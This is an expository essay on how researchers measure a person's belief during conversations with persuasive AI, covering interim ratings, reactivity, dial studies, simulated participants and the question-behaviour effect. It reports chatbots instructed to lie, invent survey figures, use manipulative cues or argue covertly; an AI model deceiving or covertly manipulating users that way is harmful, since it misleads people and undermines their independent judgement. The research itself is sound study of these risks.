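# Measuring a user's belief during a conversation without changing it

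## Belief as a quantity that changes during a conversation

Research on AI persuasion studies how conversations with chatbots and other AI systems change what people believe. Researchers usually ask each person about a belief before and after the conversation, then average the changes over many people. This method does not show how the belief changes during the conversation. To observe that, researchers need to measure it while the conversation is going on, ideally without affecting the belief.

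An invented example introduces the basic ideas. Ruth, who lives in a small town, reads the statement "The council should close the high street to cars on Saturdays" before she talks to a chatbot, and rates her agreement at 30 out of 100. The chatbot has been instructed to argue for the closure. Its first message gives sales figures from a similar town, where shops took more money once the cars had gone, and Ruth moves to 37. She replies that her mother cannot walk far. The second message describes parking for disabled drivers at both ends of the street, and she moves to 45. The third states that four in five of her neighbours already back the plan, a figure the chatbot made up, and she moves to 52. The last message is about children crossing the road on their own, and she moves to 59. On a form after the conversation, she puts 60.

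The statement Ruth rates is the *proposition*, a claim that a person can accept or reject to some extent. Her *degree of belief* is how far she accepts it, here on a scale from 0 to 100. A 45 records how strongly she agrees, not the probability she gives to the proposition being true, because a probability is an odd fit for a claim about what a council should do. Political scientists would more often call this an attitude. The chatbot is the *persuader*, and a *turn* is one message from the persuader together with the person's reply.

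The whole series of Ruth's degrees of belief is her *belief trajectory*. Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, write such a series as

$$b_{\text{pre}},\ b_1,\ \dots,\ b_T,\ b_{\text{post}}.$$

The persuader sends $T$ messages, and $b_t$ is the person's belief just after message $t$. For Ruth, $T = 4$ and the series is 30, 37, 45, 52, 59, 60. An *endpoint measurement* records only $b_{\text{pre}}$ and $b_{\text{post}}$.

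Persuaders do not always argue in favour, so a raw difference can mislead. If one person rises by 20 points under a chatbot arguing for a proposition, and another falls by 20 under a chatbot arguing against it, the average difference is zero although both chatbots succeeded. The remedy is *persuader-relative change*:

$$(b_{\text{post}} - b_{\text{pre}}) \cdot s$$

Here $s$ is +1 when the persuader argues for the proposition and −1 when it argues against. Ruth's change is (60 − 30) × 1 = 30. Someone who started at 80, heard the case against and finished at 65 would score (65 − 80) × −1 = 15. If they had finished at 90 instead, they would score −10, because they moved away from the persuader's position. In the experiments of Moore and colleagues, the chatbot argues for the proposition if the person's first rating is 50 or below, and against it otherwise.

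### What two ratings leave out

Suppose Daniel, from the same town, receives the same four arguments in the same order.

| | Before | After message 1 | After message 2 | After message 3 | After message 4 | After the conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 30 | 37 | 45 | 52 | 59 | 60 |
| Daniel | 30 | 72 | 68 | 65 | 61 | 60 |

Ruth and Daniel both have a persuader-relative change of 30, so they look the same from the endpoints alone. But the sales figures moved Daniel by 42 points and Ruth by 7. Over the last three messages, Ruth moved steadily toward the persuader's position and Daniel moved steadily away from it, so someone studying which arguments work would draw opposite conclusions about those messages from the two of them.

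Daniel also partly changed his mind back, giving up 11 of the 42 points before the conversation ended, so his final rating depends on when the conversation happened to stop. He would have looked far more persuadable than Ruth after one message, but perhaps less persuadable than her after eight. Moore and colleagues asked for a rating after every message and found the same pattern, an early jump and then a partial retreat, in a little under half of the people they traced.

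Timing matters most for the third message, which contained the fabricated survey. Ruth's belief rose by 7 points right after she read it. Daniel's had finished rising before the message arrived and was already falling. A third resident, Mina, might have gone 30, 31, 30, 58, 60, 60, with almost all of her change coming after the lie. The chatbot deceived all three, and all three ended 30 points higher. If manipulation includes using a made-up fact to bring a person to a belief, then it seems to have produced Mina's new opinion but not most of Daniel's.

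*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation (2026)* reports nine experiments with 10,101 participants. It measures *process harm* by how often the AI uses manipulative cues, and *outcome harm* by how much participants' beliefs or behaviour change compared with a baseline group. Some participants talked to a model with a covert goal and explicit instructions to use manipulative cues, and others to a model with only the covert goal. Comparing these groups can show whether the instructions make conversations more persuasive on average, but not whether a particular cue changed a particular person's belief. The transcript shows when a cue appeared, but measuring belief only before and after the conversation doesn't show when it changed.

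A full trajectory would narrow the question without settling it. Mina's jump after the third message might be a late response to the second, which she was still thinking about as she typed. A message can also have an effect that doesn't show on a graph, by stopping a belief from falling. If Daniel had stayed at exactly 68 through the third message, the lie could still have affected him, because his belief had been falling and might have reached 60 without it. To establish cause, one has to vary the message and compare people who received it with people who did not.

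### How large studies measure belief

Most evidence on AI persuasion comes from measuring belief at the endpoints of a conversation. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest set of experiments, in which UK adults talked with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political positions. Across the three studies, 42,357 people took part, some more than once; counting repeats, the total is 76,977. Conversations ran from 2 to 10 turns and averaged 7 turns and 9 minutes.

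Each participant answered the same three questions before and after. One position was that Britain should cut its carbon emissions to zero by 2050, even if that makes food, fuel and housing more expensive. Participants rated how far they opposed or supported the policy, whether it was a bad idea, and whether it would have good consequences. All three questions used a 0 to 100 scale, and the researchers reversed the second so that a high number always meant agreement. They measured the persuasive effect as the difference in average final opinion between people who had talked with a persuading model and a control group who had not, adjusting for each person's initial opinion. Many of the controls chatted with a model about something harmless, such as whether dogs are better than cats.

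Because Hackenburg and colleagues assigned whole conversations at random, two ratings were enough to compare their effects. A conversation with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, moved opinion about 9 points, compared with 6.1 for a 200-word message from the same model. Instructing models to supply facts and evidence produced an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when they were simply told to be persuasive. The researchers also followed up with some participants a month later and found that 36% to 42% of the immediate effect remained, but this measures reversal only after the conversation ended.

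One part of the study did need a measure for each turn. The researchers trained a second model to score candidate replies for persuasiveness, so that the system could pick the best of 12 or 20 each time it replied. They had 56,283 conversations to train it on, but none included a belief rating taken partway through. They therefore cut each conversation into partial ones (the first turn, the first two, and so on) and trained the model to predict from each fragment how persuasive the whole conversation would be. Participants could also give a thumbs-up to messages they found compelling, and the model was trained to predict these as a side task. Choosing replies this way added 2.3 points to the persuasive effect of the open-source models. But the scoring model had only learned which messages tend to occur in conversations that end well for the persuader. Daniel's belief peaked after the first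 message, yet every fragment of his conversation would be labeled with the same final outcome, which would not show that his belief fell during the later messages.

The gap between endpoints can be much longer than nine minutes. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 people a chatbot for eight weeks. One group's chatbot quietly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. A second group had an unmodified chatbot, and a third had the unmodified chatbot followed by one openly persuasive conversation. The eight weeks of covert persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, and the open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, the shifts were 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively.

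The 0.034 figure helps answer whether covert persuasion of this kind has an effect after two months, but it doesn't distinguish people whose beliefs never changed from people who were persuaded in the third week and had returned to their original view by the sixth. Weekly questions could have helped separate these groups, but the chatbot was supposed to raise the policy only when the user's own conversation led there. A questionnaire about the policy every Monday would have put it in everyone's mind and might have revealed the attempt to persuade them.

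### Error, bias and reactivity

In the story of Ruth and Daniel the ratings simply are the beliefs, because the story says so. A real rating is an answer to a question, and it can go wrong in ways that call for different remedies. Write $r_t$ for the answer a person gives and $b_t$ for the belief at that moment:

$$r_t = b_t + c_t + e_t$$

The last term, $e_t$, is *random error*. Ruth might put the slider at 45 now and 41 a minute later without having changed her mind, because she has no exact number in her head. These errors fall in both directions, so averaging over several people or several questions on one topic reduces them. This is a reason to ask three questions rather than one.

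Random error does less harm to an average than to a single trajectory, where a random change of four points can look like a small effect of a message. It can also look like persuasion when the first answer determines which side the persuader takes. Suppose everyone's true belief is 50, nobody is persuaded, and each answer is independently 40 or 60 with equal probability. People who first answer 40 hear the case in favour, and their second answers average 50, a gain of 10 points for the persuader. People who first answer 60 hear the case against, and their second answers also average 50, another gain of 10. The average persuader-relative change is therefore 10 points, even though nobody was persuaded. Researchers can correct for this with a control group scored by the same rule, since it will show the same 10-point change.

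The middle term, $c_t$, is *bias*, a consistent error in one direction. Ruth may add five points to her answer because she thinks the researchers would like her to agree. Averaging over a thousand people who all do this doesn't remove the five points. If she adds them both before and after the conversation, the bias cancels when the two answers are subtracted. If she adds them only afterwards, because she worked out during the conversation what the study is about, her measured change is five points too large.

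*Reactivity* is a change in $b_t$ itself, caused by asking about the belief, so it has no separate term in the equation. Suppose Daniel would have finished the conversation at 60 if nobody had asked him for a rating. A researcher asks after the first message, and he answers 72. Giving that answer keeps him from drifting back as far as he would have, and he finishes at 70. All his answers may be accurate, but his belief has still followed a different trajectory because he was asked. Better wording of the scale may not fix this, and a larger sample certainly won't, because the measurement correctly records a belief that it has changed. The size of the disturbance is the difference between Daniel's belief when asked and what it would have been had nobody asked, and no one can observe both in the same person.

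Endpoint measurement is also subject to reactivity, since $b_{\text{pre}}$ comes from a question too. Hackenburg and colleagues had participants rate the policy and then explain their view in writing before the conversation began, which requires considerable reflection. Their control group also rated the policy beforehand, so any shift that the questions produced equally in both groups cancels out. But if putting a view into words makes people harder to persuade, that effect would not cancel, because it matters only for people whom someone then tries to persuade. The study would then understate how persuasive the models are with people who have not first written down their views.

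There are two ways to measure belief at the points in between. One is to ask the person to rate their own belief at a turn during the conversation, which yields an *interim self-report*. Its main weakness is reactivity, and Moore and colleagues acknowledge that repeated questions may lead participants to settle on stable answers. The other is to have a human reader or a computer model estimate the position expressed in what the person writes anyway. This *inferred stance* adds no question to the conversation and so cannot disturb it in that way, but it measures what people say, which may differ from what they believe. Ruth may write a polite "fair point" while her belief is still at 30.

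## Asking for a rating after every message

Researchers recorded people's reactions during a message long before chatbots existed. In the late 1930s, Paul Lazarsfeld and Frank Stanton built the Program Analyzer, which let radio listeners press one button when they liked what they heard and another when they disliked it. The modern version is *real-time response measurement*, in which viewers of a televised election debate usually press buttons or turn a dial while the candidates speak. Broadcasters sometimes show the audience's average as a moving line called "the worm".

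*Assessing reception and individual responses to media messages* (Maier, 2013) gives an example of how second-by-second ratings can test a claim about a message's effect. In a 2005 debate, the German chancellor, Gerhard Schröder, answered a question about his wife's part in the campaign and finished by saying that he loved her. Experts and politicians thought the remark had made a strong impression on viewers, but the ratings showed no special response to it.

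### What a dial records

*Reliability and Validity of Real-Time Response Measurement* (Maier, Maurer and colleagues, 2007) compared two studies of the same debate from the 2002 German election. Viewers turned dials in one study and pressed buttons in the other. The researchers calculated how far each audience favoured one candidate over the other, second by second, and found a correlation of 0.39 between the two studies. In key passages it reached 0.69.

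Maier takes these figures to mean that both devices are reliable. Papastefanou (2013), in *Reliability and Validity of RTR Measurement Device*, disagrees, noting that researchers in the 1940s got correlations of 0.80 to 0.99 by splitting a single set of responses in half. That test is easier to pass because both halves come from the same device. Still, a correlation of 0.39 means that the two lines share only about 15% of their variation, which is not much if the aim is to identify which sentence moved people.

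The evidence on validity is better. Party supporters rated their own candidate more favourably, as expected, and ratings during the debate matched viewers' later verdicts on who had won. Papastefanou notes that, after accounting for party loyalty, the ratings helped to predict the verdict in only one of the two studies. Waldvogel, Wagschal and colleagues (2021), in *Validität und Reliabilität virtualisierter RTR-Messungen*, later had viewers rate candidates online in three state election debates. They found a strong link between ratings and verdicts in all three, again allowing for party loyalty. But when they repeatedly divided the audience into two samples, the two samples' ratings over time agreed only moderately and in some cases weakly.

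These studies all measure how viewers judge a candidate. In *Assessing the Impact of Political Involvement on the Reliability and Validity*, a field study of the 2017 German election, participants read that they could rate a person for any reason and decide for themselves what counted as good or bad. A viewer could press "good" because a candidate was funny, had just embarrassed an opponent, or belonged to the party the viewer supported. In *Studying Real-Time Audience Responses to Political Messages*, Coleman, Moss and Martinez-Perez (2018) criticise the worm for collecting positive and negative responses without examining why people give them.

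A user's approval of a speaker can change independently of their belief in a proposition. Ruth might turn a dial up when the chatbot mentions parking for disabled drivers, because she is glad someone has thought of her mother, yet still be no more willing to close the high street. Adding up her moments of approval would not measure how strongly she believes the street should be closed.

A dial also stays where the viewer left it. If it rests at 6 out of 7 for a minute, the viewer may have approved the whole time or forgotten about the dial. Buttons reset after each press, but then it is unclear what a viewer means by not pressing one. In the 2017 study, not pressing a button counted as a neutral rating.

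Maier also reports a test of whether the devices disturb their users. Students watched excerpts from a 2009 debate with a dial, with buttons or with no device. When the candidates spoke in turn without interruption, the devices made no difference to what the students remembered. When the candidates argued fiercely, students with a device remembered less. Yet students with a device mostly disagreed that operating it had distracted them, even after the heated debate. The groups were small, from 21 to 39 people, and the experiment measured memory rather than opinion. But the effect was revealed only by comparison with students who had no device, which shows why researchers cannot simply ask participants whether a measurement disturbed them.

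### From a speaker to a proposition

An interim self-report also takes place partway through the conversation, but the person rates one fixed proposition instead of a speaker. The meaning of the rating depends on several choices.

The question should have the same wording each time and measure the user's current belief, as in "How much do you support closing the high street?" A question about change, such as "Did that message change your mind?", is prone to a known problem called *response substitution*, in which people answer a different question from the one they were asked. Ruth might say that a message changed her mind a great deal when she means only that she agrees with it.

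The scale determines which changes are visible. Ruth's ratings on the 0 to 100 scale were 30, 37, 45, 52, 59 and 60. If she had chosen from five boxes of about 20 points each, she would have ticked the second box twice and the third four times, so her steady climb would have looked like a single jump after the second message. A finer scale avoids this but picks up more random error.

The rating also depends on when in the turn the user gives it. If Ruth rates her belief before she types a reply, the rating reflects the chatbot's message and whatever she thought while reading it, but having just put down 45 may affect what she writes. If she rates it afterwards, the rating also includes any effect of writing the reply, since explaining a view can make people more or less sure of it.

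Finally, the rating can affect the conversation if the persuader sees it. A chatbot that is shown Ruth's rating of 45 can change its approach. If Ruth knows that the chatbot can see her rating, she may also choose a number for its effect, for instance by entering 80 so that the chatbot will stop.

### PersuasionTrace

Moore and colleagues built a web platform, PersuasionTrace, to collect the ratings. It recorded 255 completed rounds between January and May 2026, each consisting of one person's conversation about one proposition. Participants read at the start that they would rate their support for the proposition before the conversation, after each message they received, and after the conversation. They rated it on a scale from 0 to 100, which the researchers report as 0 to 1.

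The persuader was GPT-5, an OpenAI model. Its instructions required it to argue only for its assigned side and allowed it to lie. Each message was limited to 300 characters, typically two to four short sentences. The published instructions don't include any direction to use the ratings, although the first rating determines which side GPT-5 takes.

A participant in a four-message round rates the same proposition six times. The median text round took 9 minutes and 16 seconds, so participants gave a rating roughly every minute and a half, with only a few new sentences to read in between.

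The rounds fall into five groups, or cohorts:

| Cohort | Rounds | Conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 32 | Four text messages from GPT-5 on a stock debating proposition, such as whether students should wear school uniforms |
| Personal | 106 | A real decision in the participant's own life, with 2 to 10 turns |
| Audio | 24 | Spoken messages of up to 30 seconds, with a transcript on screen |
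| Related-belief | 84 | Four text messages on one proposition, plus a survey about connected beliefs |
| Control | 9 | A chat on a non-political topic unrelated to the proposition being rated |

Participants in the personal cohort described a decision that felt morally or emotionally weighty, and a language model turned it into a statement beginning with words such as "I should". The researchers hoped people would rate these statements carefully because they cared about them. The researchers couldn't pay for accuracy because there is no correct answer to check a person's support for school uniforms against.

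The standard, personal and audio cohorts all moved further toward the persuader's side than the control cohort. After correction for three comparisons, the largest p-value was 0.002, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. The sizes of the differences are much less certain because there were only nine control rounds. If one control participant had moved another 30 points, the control average would have changed by more than 3 points. The researchers also filled the cohorts by quota and collected some of them at different times, so the people in them may differ for reasons unrelated to the conversation.

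### Two groups of trajectories

The analysis of how beliefs moved within a conversation uses the 84 related-belief rounds, all on the proposition "Social media are making people stupid." In one group of 44 people, belief hardly moved. Their average final change toward the persuader's side was 0.039, or about 4 points out of 100. In the other group, of 40, the average was 0.437, or about 44 points. The average over everyone, about 23 points, describes neither group well. The second group made much of its movement early and then partly drifted back.

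Moore and colleagues formed the groups by turning each trajectory into a set of numbers describing its size and shape, then applying *k-means clustering*. This procedure starts with a chosen number of centres, here two. It assigns each trajectory to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its trajectories, and repeats both steps until the assignments stop changing.

K-means returns as many groups as the researcher requests, whether or not the data fall into natural groups. If the final changes had been spread evenly from 0 to 60 points, k-means set to two clusters would still have split people into those who moved less and those who moved more, with averages far apart. Moore and colleagues say that the overall amount of movement largely drives their clusters, and that distinguishing finer differences in timing will take larger datasets. So the results show that people varied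 a great deal, but they are weak evidence for two distinct kinds of person.

People who started with a higher rating were more likely to be in the group that moved. In this cohort, 54 of the 84 people started at 65 or above, so GPT-5 argued against the proposition with those people, and someone who starts at 95 has more room to fall than someone who starts at 55. Part of an early drop may also come from random error in the first rating, which can look like persuasion when that rating decides which side the persuader takes.

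Emotional appeals were also more common in conversations with people whose ratings moved. But in a smaller set of annotated conversations, neither emotional appeals nor appeals to facts and logic clearly predicted total change. The only clear predictor was the persuader's attempts to build up its own credibility, which went with less persuasion. Both analyses average the persuader's style over a whole conversation, so they don't test whether a particular message led to the next change in the ratings. Interim ratings would be most useful for answering that question.

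Moore and colleagues call their behavioural findings provisional because the numbers are small and the analyses are correlational. GPT-5's messages depended on how the conversation developed, so it may have turned to emotional appeals because a person already seemed to be wavering.

### What the questions may have done

Moore and colleagues' warning about repeated questions applies to all of these trajectories. The data cannot show how large the effect was, because no listed cohort had the conversation without the questions. The control cohort talked about something else, so it only serves as a comparison for the effect of the arguments.

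GPT-5 may simply have failed to convince the 44 people who barely moved, in which case they would have ended about 4 points from where they began even without the interim questions. Or they might have moved by 15 points without those questions, but giving a number after the first message committed them to it. Psychologists have tested this sort of commitment in experiments on interim judgments. Both explanations predict exactly the ratings that Moore and colleagues collected, and they differ only in how far these people would have moved if nobody had asked for interim ratings.

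The partial retreat among the other 40 also has at least two possible explanations. They may have thought of objections once the first surprise had worn off. Or the questions may have prompted the retreat. Someone who has to record an 80 and then, two minutes later, a 30 might notice how far they have moved and wonder whether they were too easily led. In an ordinary conversation, nothing would have drawn their attention to the change.

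Participants knew that a rating would follow each message, so they may also have read more critically than usual, looking for something to judge. The related-belief cohort, whose trajectories Moore and colleagues analysed most closely, answered the most questions. Its members also rated connected claims before and after the conversation, such as whether constant use of algorithmic feeds shortens people's attention spans. A person might base a view about social media on such claims, so rating them beforehand may have led people to work out their position before GPT-5 wrote anything.

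The trajectories may still be accurate, because the interim questions might barely change people's beliefs. To find out, researchers would have to randomly assign people either to answer those questions or to skip them.

### Language models that rate themselves

Conversations with human participants are slow and expensive, and some researchers have replaced the participant with a second language model. In *Persuade Me if You Can*, Bozdag, Mehri and colleagues (2025) had seven models, including GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B, try to persuade one another. The model being persuaded begins with a message about the claim and a score from 1 (completely oppose) to 5 (completely support), then gives a new score with each reply. It can see its own earlier scores, but the persuader sees only the conversation.

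The researchers summarise each conversation by the *normalised change in agreement*, which compares the change with the largest change possible in that direction. If the score rises from $s_0$ to $s_t$, the formula is

$$\frac{s_t - s_0}{5 - s_0},$$

and if it falls, the divisor is $s_0 - 1$. A model that goes from 2 to 4 has made two of the three possible steps up, which gives 2/3. One that goes from 2 to 1 has made the only possible step down, which gives −1. A single step toward opposition can therefore cancel out a complete conversion in another conversation.

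Persuasion was more effective in the first two turns. This resembles the early movement of the 40 people in PersuasionTrace, but the test's design makes this pattern more likely. A model that goes from 2 to 4 can rise only one more step. Once it reaches 5 after an argument, the conversation stops and the model gives its final decision, so the test can't show whether further messages would have lowered its rating.

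Bozdag and colleagues argue that the scores are a reliable proxy for belief change in their tests, because the scores agree with human annotators' judgments and with the models' choices on multiple-choice tasks. This agreement supports using the scores to study how easily models are persuaded, one of the researchers' main aims. It doesn't show that a person would respond to the same arguments in the same way.

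Moore and colleagues tested that further step by having language models play the participant. In the simplest version, the model replies to the persuader and reports its current agreement in the same output. As a check, the researchers replaced GPT-5's arguments with one repeated sentence stating either that the proposition was true or that it was false. The simplest simulated participant moved about 8 points more in response to this sentence than to GPT-5's arguments, and a version that also tracked related beliefs moved about 10 points more. No human participants received the repeated sentence, so the researchers are assuming that people would not find it more convincing than an argument, which seems safe.

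The simulated participants could also respond unevenly to arguments for and against a proposition. On whether felons should regain the right to vote, one that started at 0.01 rose to 0.93 when GPT-5 argued in favour. When it started at 0.99 and GPT-5 argued against, it didn't move. A researcher relying on this simulated participant would conclude that GPT-5 was either extraordinarily persuasive or completely ineffective, depending on which side it argued.

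As an alternative, Moore and colleagues built a simulated participant whose belief is stored outside the language model, in a *Bayesian network*. This is a set of claims whose probabilities depend on one another. A language model breaks each message into arguments and estimates which claims each argument affects and how strongly. The program then adjusts the probabilities by a fixed rule. For example, an argument that multiplies a claim's odds by 1.4 raises the claim's probability from 0.50 to 0.58. Another prompt turns the result into a conversational reply. Because the belief is stored as a number, the researchers can read it at any turn without asking a question.

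This version moved about 7 points less for the repeated sentence than for GPT-5's arguments. A language model acting as judge gave it 81 out of 100 for resembling a human participant, against 80 for real people and 64 for the ordinary simulations. But the ordinary simulations did about as well as the Bayesian one in a more direct comparison, which used a single proposition and GPT-5 as the persuader. The researchers started each simulated participant from a real person's ratings and measured how far its later ratings were from that person's. The average error was 0.143 for the Bayesian version and 0.145 for both of the others. Predicting each person's ratings from those of other people with similar starting beliefs gave an error of 0.151. The ordinary simulations failed when the persuader or its side changed, which is what a researcher comparing persuaders would want to vary.

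Simulated participants are even less help in finding out how repeated requests for ratings affect people. With a language model, a researcher can copy the conversation after any message, ask the copy for a rating, and let the original continue without the question. Comparing this with a second run, in which the earlier scores remain in the text, would show how much those scores affect the model's later answers. But a person's earlier answers affect later ones through memory, and perhaps through a wish to appear consistent. To measure that effect, researchers need to compare people who gave interim ratings with people who did not.

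## The question-behaviour effect and what it implies for belief

The *question-behaviour effect* is the finding that asking people about an action changes how likely they are to do it. Psychologists and marketing researchers have tested it in more than a hundred comparisons between people who answered a question and people who did not. Nearly all of these comparisons measured what people did afterwards, such as giving blood, voting or buying a computer.

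*The question-behaviour effect* (Wilding, Conner and colleagues, 2016) traces the finding to Steven Sherman's 1980 work. Sherman asked some people to predict whether they would do something and did not ask others. When the action was socially desirable, 31% of those who had made a prediction later reported doing it, against 4% of the rest. When it was undesirable, the figures were 40% and 68%.

Sherman called this a *self-erasing error of prediction*. People predict that they will behave better than they would have if no one had asked, but making the prediction leads them to act more in line with it, which removes part of the error. Later researchers called the effect *self-prophecy* when they asked people to predict their actions, and *mere measurement* when they asked about intentions. The newer name, the *question-behaviour effect*, covers both.

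### One experiment and its reanalysis

*The impact of asking intention or self-prediction questions on subsequent behaviour* (Wood, Conner and colleagues, 2015) illustrates the effect with a 2006 experiment by Patti Williams, Lauren Block and Gavan Fitzsimons. The paper reports that asking students about their intentions to exercise raised self-reported exercise rates two months later from 14% to 26%.

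In the experiment, about half of the 167 students rated how likely they were to exercise during the next two months, and the rest rated how likely they were to use illegal drugs. Two months later, everyone reported how many times they had done each. Each group served as the control for the behaviour it had not been asked to predict.

Schneider, Tahk and Krosnick (2007), in *Reconsidering the impact of behavior prediction questions on illegal drug use*, reanalysed the data and found that the original researchers had miscalculated their test statistics. With the correct figures, the difference in how often the two groups exercised has a p-value of 0.21, so chance could easily have produced it. (This test used the number of times students exercised, not the percentages that Wood and colleagues give.)

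The students who had answered about drugs did report more drug use, an average of 2.8 occasions against 1.1 for those who had not. But much of the gap came from two students who each reported 50 occasions after rating themselves extremely unlikely to use drugs at all. Without those two, the average fell to 1.7, and Schneider and colleagues found no significant difference with any of the 13 statistical tests they tried. Dropping them is debatable, since some students do use drugs almost daily, but the result is weak evidence because it depends on two people.

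### How large the effect is

Five meta-analyses give quite different average effects. Wood and colleagues pooled published tests of questions about intentions and predictions, while Wilding and colleagues included more kinds of question. *A Meta-Analytic Synthesis of the Question-Behavior Effect* (Spangenberg, Kareklas and colleagues, 2016) covered both published and unpublished papers. *The question-behavior effect* (Rodrigues, O'Brien and French, 2015) included only randomised trials with health-related outcomes. *Asking questions changes health-related behavior* (Miles, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2020) updated that review with trials published up to July 2018.

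All five report a *standardised difference*, $d$. This is the gap between the averages of the asked and unasked groups, divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals differ from one another. For an action that people either do or don't do, a common approximation is that asking multiplies the odds of doing it by

$$e^{\pi d/\sqrt{3}}.$$

When $d$ is 0.24, the odds rise by a factor of about 1.55. If 50 out of 100 people would act without being asked the question, about 61 out of 100 would act after being asked it. The last column of the table applies the same conversion to each average.

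| Meta-analysis | What it pooled | $d$ (95% interval) | Asked people who would act, if 50 in 100 unasked people would |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spangenberg and colleagues | 104 studies, many kinds of behaviour | 0.28 (0.24 to 0.32) | 62 |
| Wood and colleagues | 116 tests, many kinds of behaviour | 0.24 (0.18 to 0.30) | 61 |
| Wilding and colleagues | 94 tests, many kinds of behaviour | 0.14 (0.11 to 0.18) | 56 |
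| Rodrigues and colleagues | 33 randomised comparisons, health | 0.09 (0.04 to 0.13) | 54 |
| Miles and colleagues | 43 randomised comparisons, health | 0.06 (0.02 to 0.09) | 53 |

Some of the disagreement comes from where the studies took place. Wood and colleagues found an average effect of 0.38 in laboratory studies and 0.17 in the field. Researchers measured the behaviour immediately after the question in 91% of the laboratory tests, but in only 4% of the field tests. The effect may therefore fade with time, or people in a laboratory may feel more pressure to act as they said they would, and it is hard to separate these explanations. The health trials mostly have long delays. In a typical one, researchers post a questionnaire and check months later who turned up for a screening or a vaccination.

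The selection of studies probably matters too. Wood and colleagues included only studies that used one of the effect's names. Researchers who happened to question only one group in a trial, and found no difference, would have had little reason to use any of those names.

Some studies also combined questions with other contact that could have affected behaviour. In one trial, blood donors who received a questionnaire gave blood more often than donors who did not. The researchers had also sent reminders and thank-you notes, and 82% of the questionnaires came back. Rodrigues and colleagues point to two later trials without reminders, in which between half and two-thirds of the questionnaires came back and donations did not rise. The questions may have worked in the first trial because more people answered them, or the extra letters may have increased donations.

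Unpublished results are a bigger worry. To have an 80% chance of a significant result, an experiment needs about 270 people in each group if $d$ is 0.24, and about 4,400 if it is 0.06. The exercise experiment had about 84. A small experiment reaches significance mainly when chance has exaggerated the effect, so if journals publish the significant results and researchers shelve the rest, the published average will be too high. Wood and colleagues found that the least precise studies had the largest effects, which is the pattern this would produce. They used a standard correction that fills in the results of studies that seem to be missing. It added 18 studies and lowered the average to 0.15.

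*Preregistration*, the public recording of a study's plan before it begins, makes unreported results easier to notice. Miles and colleagues found an average effect of 0.09 in the 37 studies that were not preregistered. In the six that were, which had 59,053 participants, the average was −0.02, with an interval from −0.07 to 0.04. In the largest of the six, 39,538 UK adults were sent a letter about bowel cancer screening. Half of the letters came with a questionnaire that asked, among other things, whether the recipient would regret not taking part. The questionnaire made no detectable difference to how many people were screened.

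Six studies are not many, and their results vary more than chance would explain. Miles and colleagues also found that the effect remained, at 0.07, when they kept only studies with a low risk of bias from problems such as poor randomisation. They conclude that the effect is probably real but small and inconsistent, though they accept that publication bias might explain it. This seems right for health behaviour months later. But the preregistered studies all waited at least three months before measuring anything, so they cannot show what happens within minutes of a question. The evidence on that comes mostly from the laboratory experiments, where the effects are larger and the safeguards against selective publication are weaker.

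### Why a question might change an action

Four explanations have received most of the attention, and they lead to different predictions about a belief rating in the middle of a conversation.

One explanation for the effect is that a question brings an attitude to mind and makes it easier to recall later, so people act on it more. Fitzsimons and Williams (2000), in *Asking Questions Can Change Choice Behavior*, found that people who had reported their intentions were more likely to choose options they liked and that came easily to mind, however much attention they had to spare. In an experiment that Spangenberg and colleagues describe, a question about buying candy bars led people to choose liked brands more often and disliked brands less often.

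For Ruth, who began at 30, this predicts that rating the closure would remind her of her doubts just as the chatbot's next argument arrived, so she would change her view less than if nobody had asked. Later in the conversation, rating could have the opposite effect, because the attitude that comes to mind may be the one the chatbot has just given her.

Tests have given this explanation little support. For each study, Wood and colleagues estimated how favourable people's attitudes were and how many people had answered the questions that would activate them. The combined score was related to the size of the effect, but it explained less than 0.1% of the variation between studies, and the relation disappeared when they took other features into account. Asking more questions didn't produce larger effects either, although most studies asked only one about intentions or predictions. Spangenberg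 and colleagues report that later research did not support a variant of the explanation, in which repeated questions make attitudes more extreme. Such an effect would matter a great deal when someone rates the same proposition six times.

The second explanation is *cognitive dissonance*, the discomfort of noticing an inconsistency in oneself. A question about exercise may remind people that they ought to exercise and haven't been, and exercising relieves the discomfort. If so, asking for a belief rating should change the belief most when one answer is socially approved. If Ruth is asked how far she agrees that she should visit her mother more often, she might drift towards yes whichever side the chatbot took, while a question about Saturday traffic would affect her belief less.

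When Wilding and colleagues reviewed the evidence, no published study of the effect had measured this discomfort directly. Wood and colleagues had raters judge how uncomfortable each study's participants would feel if they fell short, and the ratings did not predict the size of the effect. Wilding and colleagues also report an experiment on bowel cancer screening. After a questionnaire about screening, 97.8% of people returned their test kits, compared with 94.5% after an unrelated questionnaire. When people were offered £5 to complete the screening questionnaire, 94.3% returned their kits. Dissonance could explain this, because people who expect money can attribute their answers to the payment and feel less need to act on them.

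A third possibility involves *processing fluency*, the ease with which people think about something. Answering a question rehearses a later decision, and people may mistake the resulting ease for a wish to act. In one experiment, a question about a single new brand of ice cream affected people's choices, but questions about two new brands, or about ice cream in general, did not. The effect should therefore be largest when the question closely matches the later decision. If a slider reappears with the same wording after every message, each question matches the next exactly. Ruth's previous answer might then come easily and feel right, and her ratings would change too little. But across the studies Wood and colleagues pooled, a closer match was not associated with a larger effect.

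Sherman himself suggested mental simulation as the explanation. People who predict an action imagine doing it, and the imagined scene later guides what they do. In three experiments, Levav and Fitzsimons found larger effects when the action was easier to picture, but Wood and colleagues found the opposite relation across studies. Mental simulation also requires an action to imagine, so it might apply to the "I should" statements in PersuasionTrace but hardly applies to "Social media are making people stupid."

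Williams, Fitzsimons and Block (2004), in *When Consumers Do Not Recognize "Benign" Intention Questions as Persuasion Attempts*, found that the effect also depends on people not seeing the question as an attempt to persuade them. People who do see it that way adjust their behaviour to compensate, if they have enough attention to spare. Someone already arguing with a chatbot may be suspicious of a rating scale that appears after every message, and being asked could then make them more guarded.

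### From actions to beliefs

Applying these studies to belief ratings assumes that asking people about an action changes how they act. This is probably true on average, although the change may be too small to matter after a few months.

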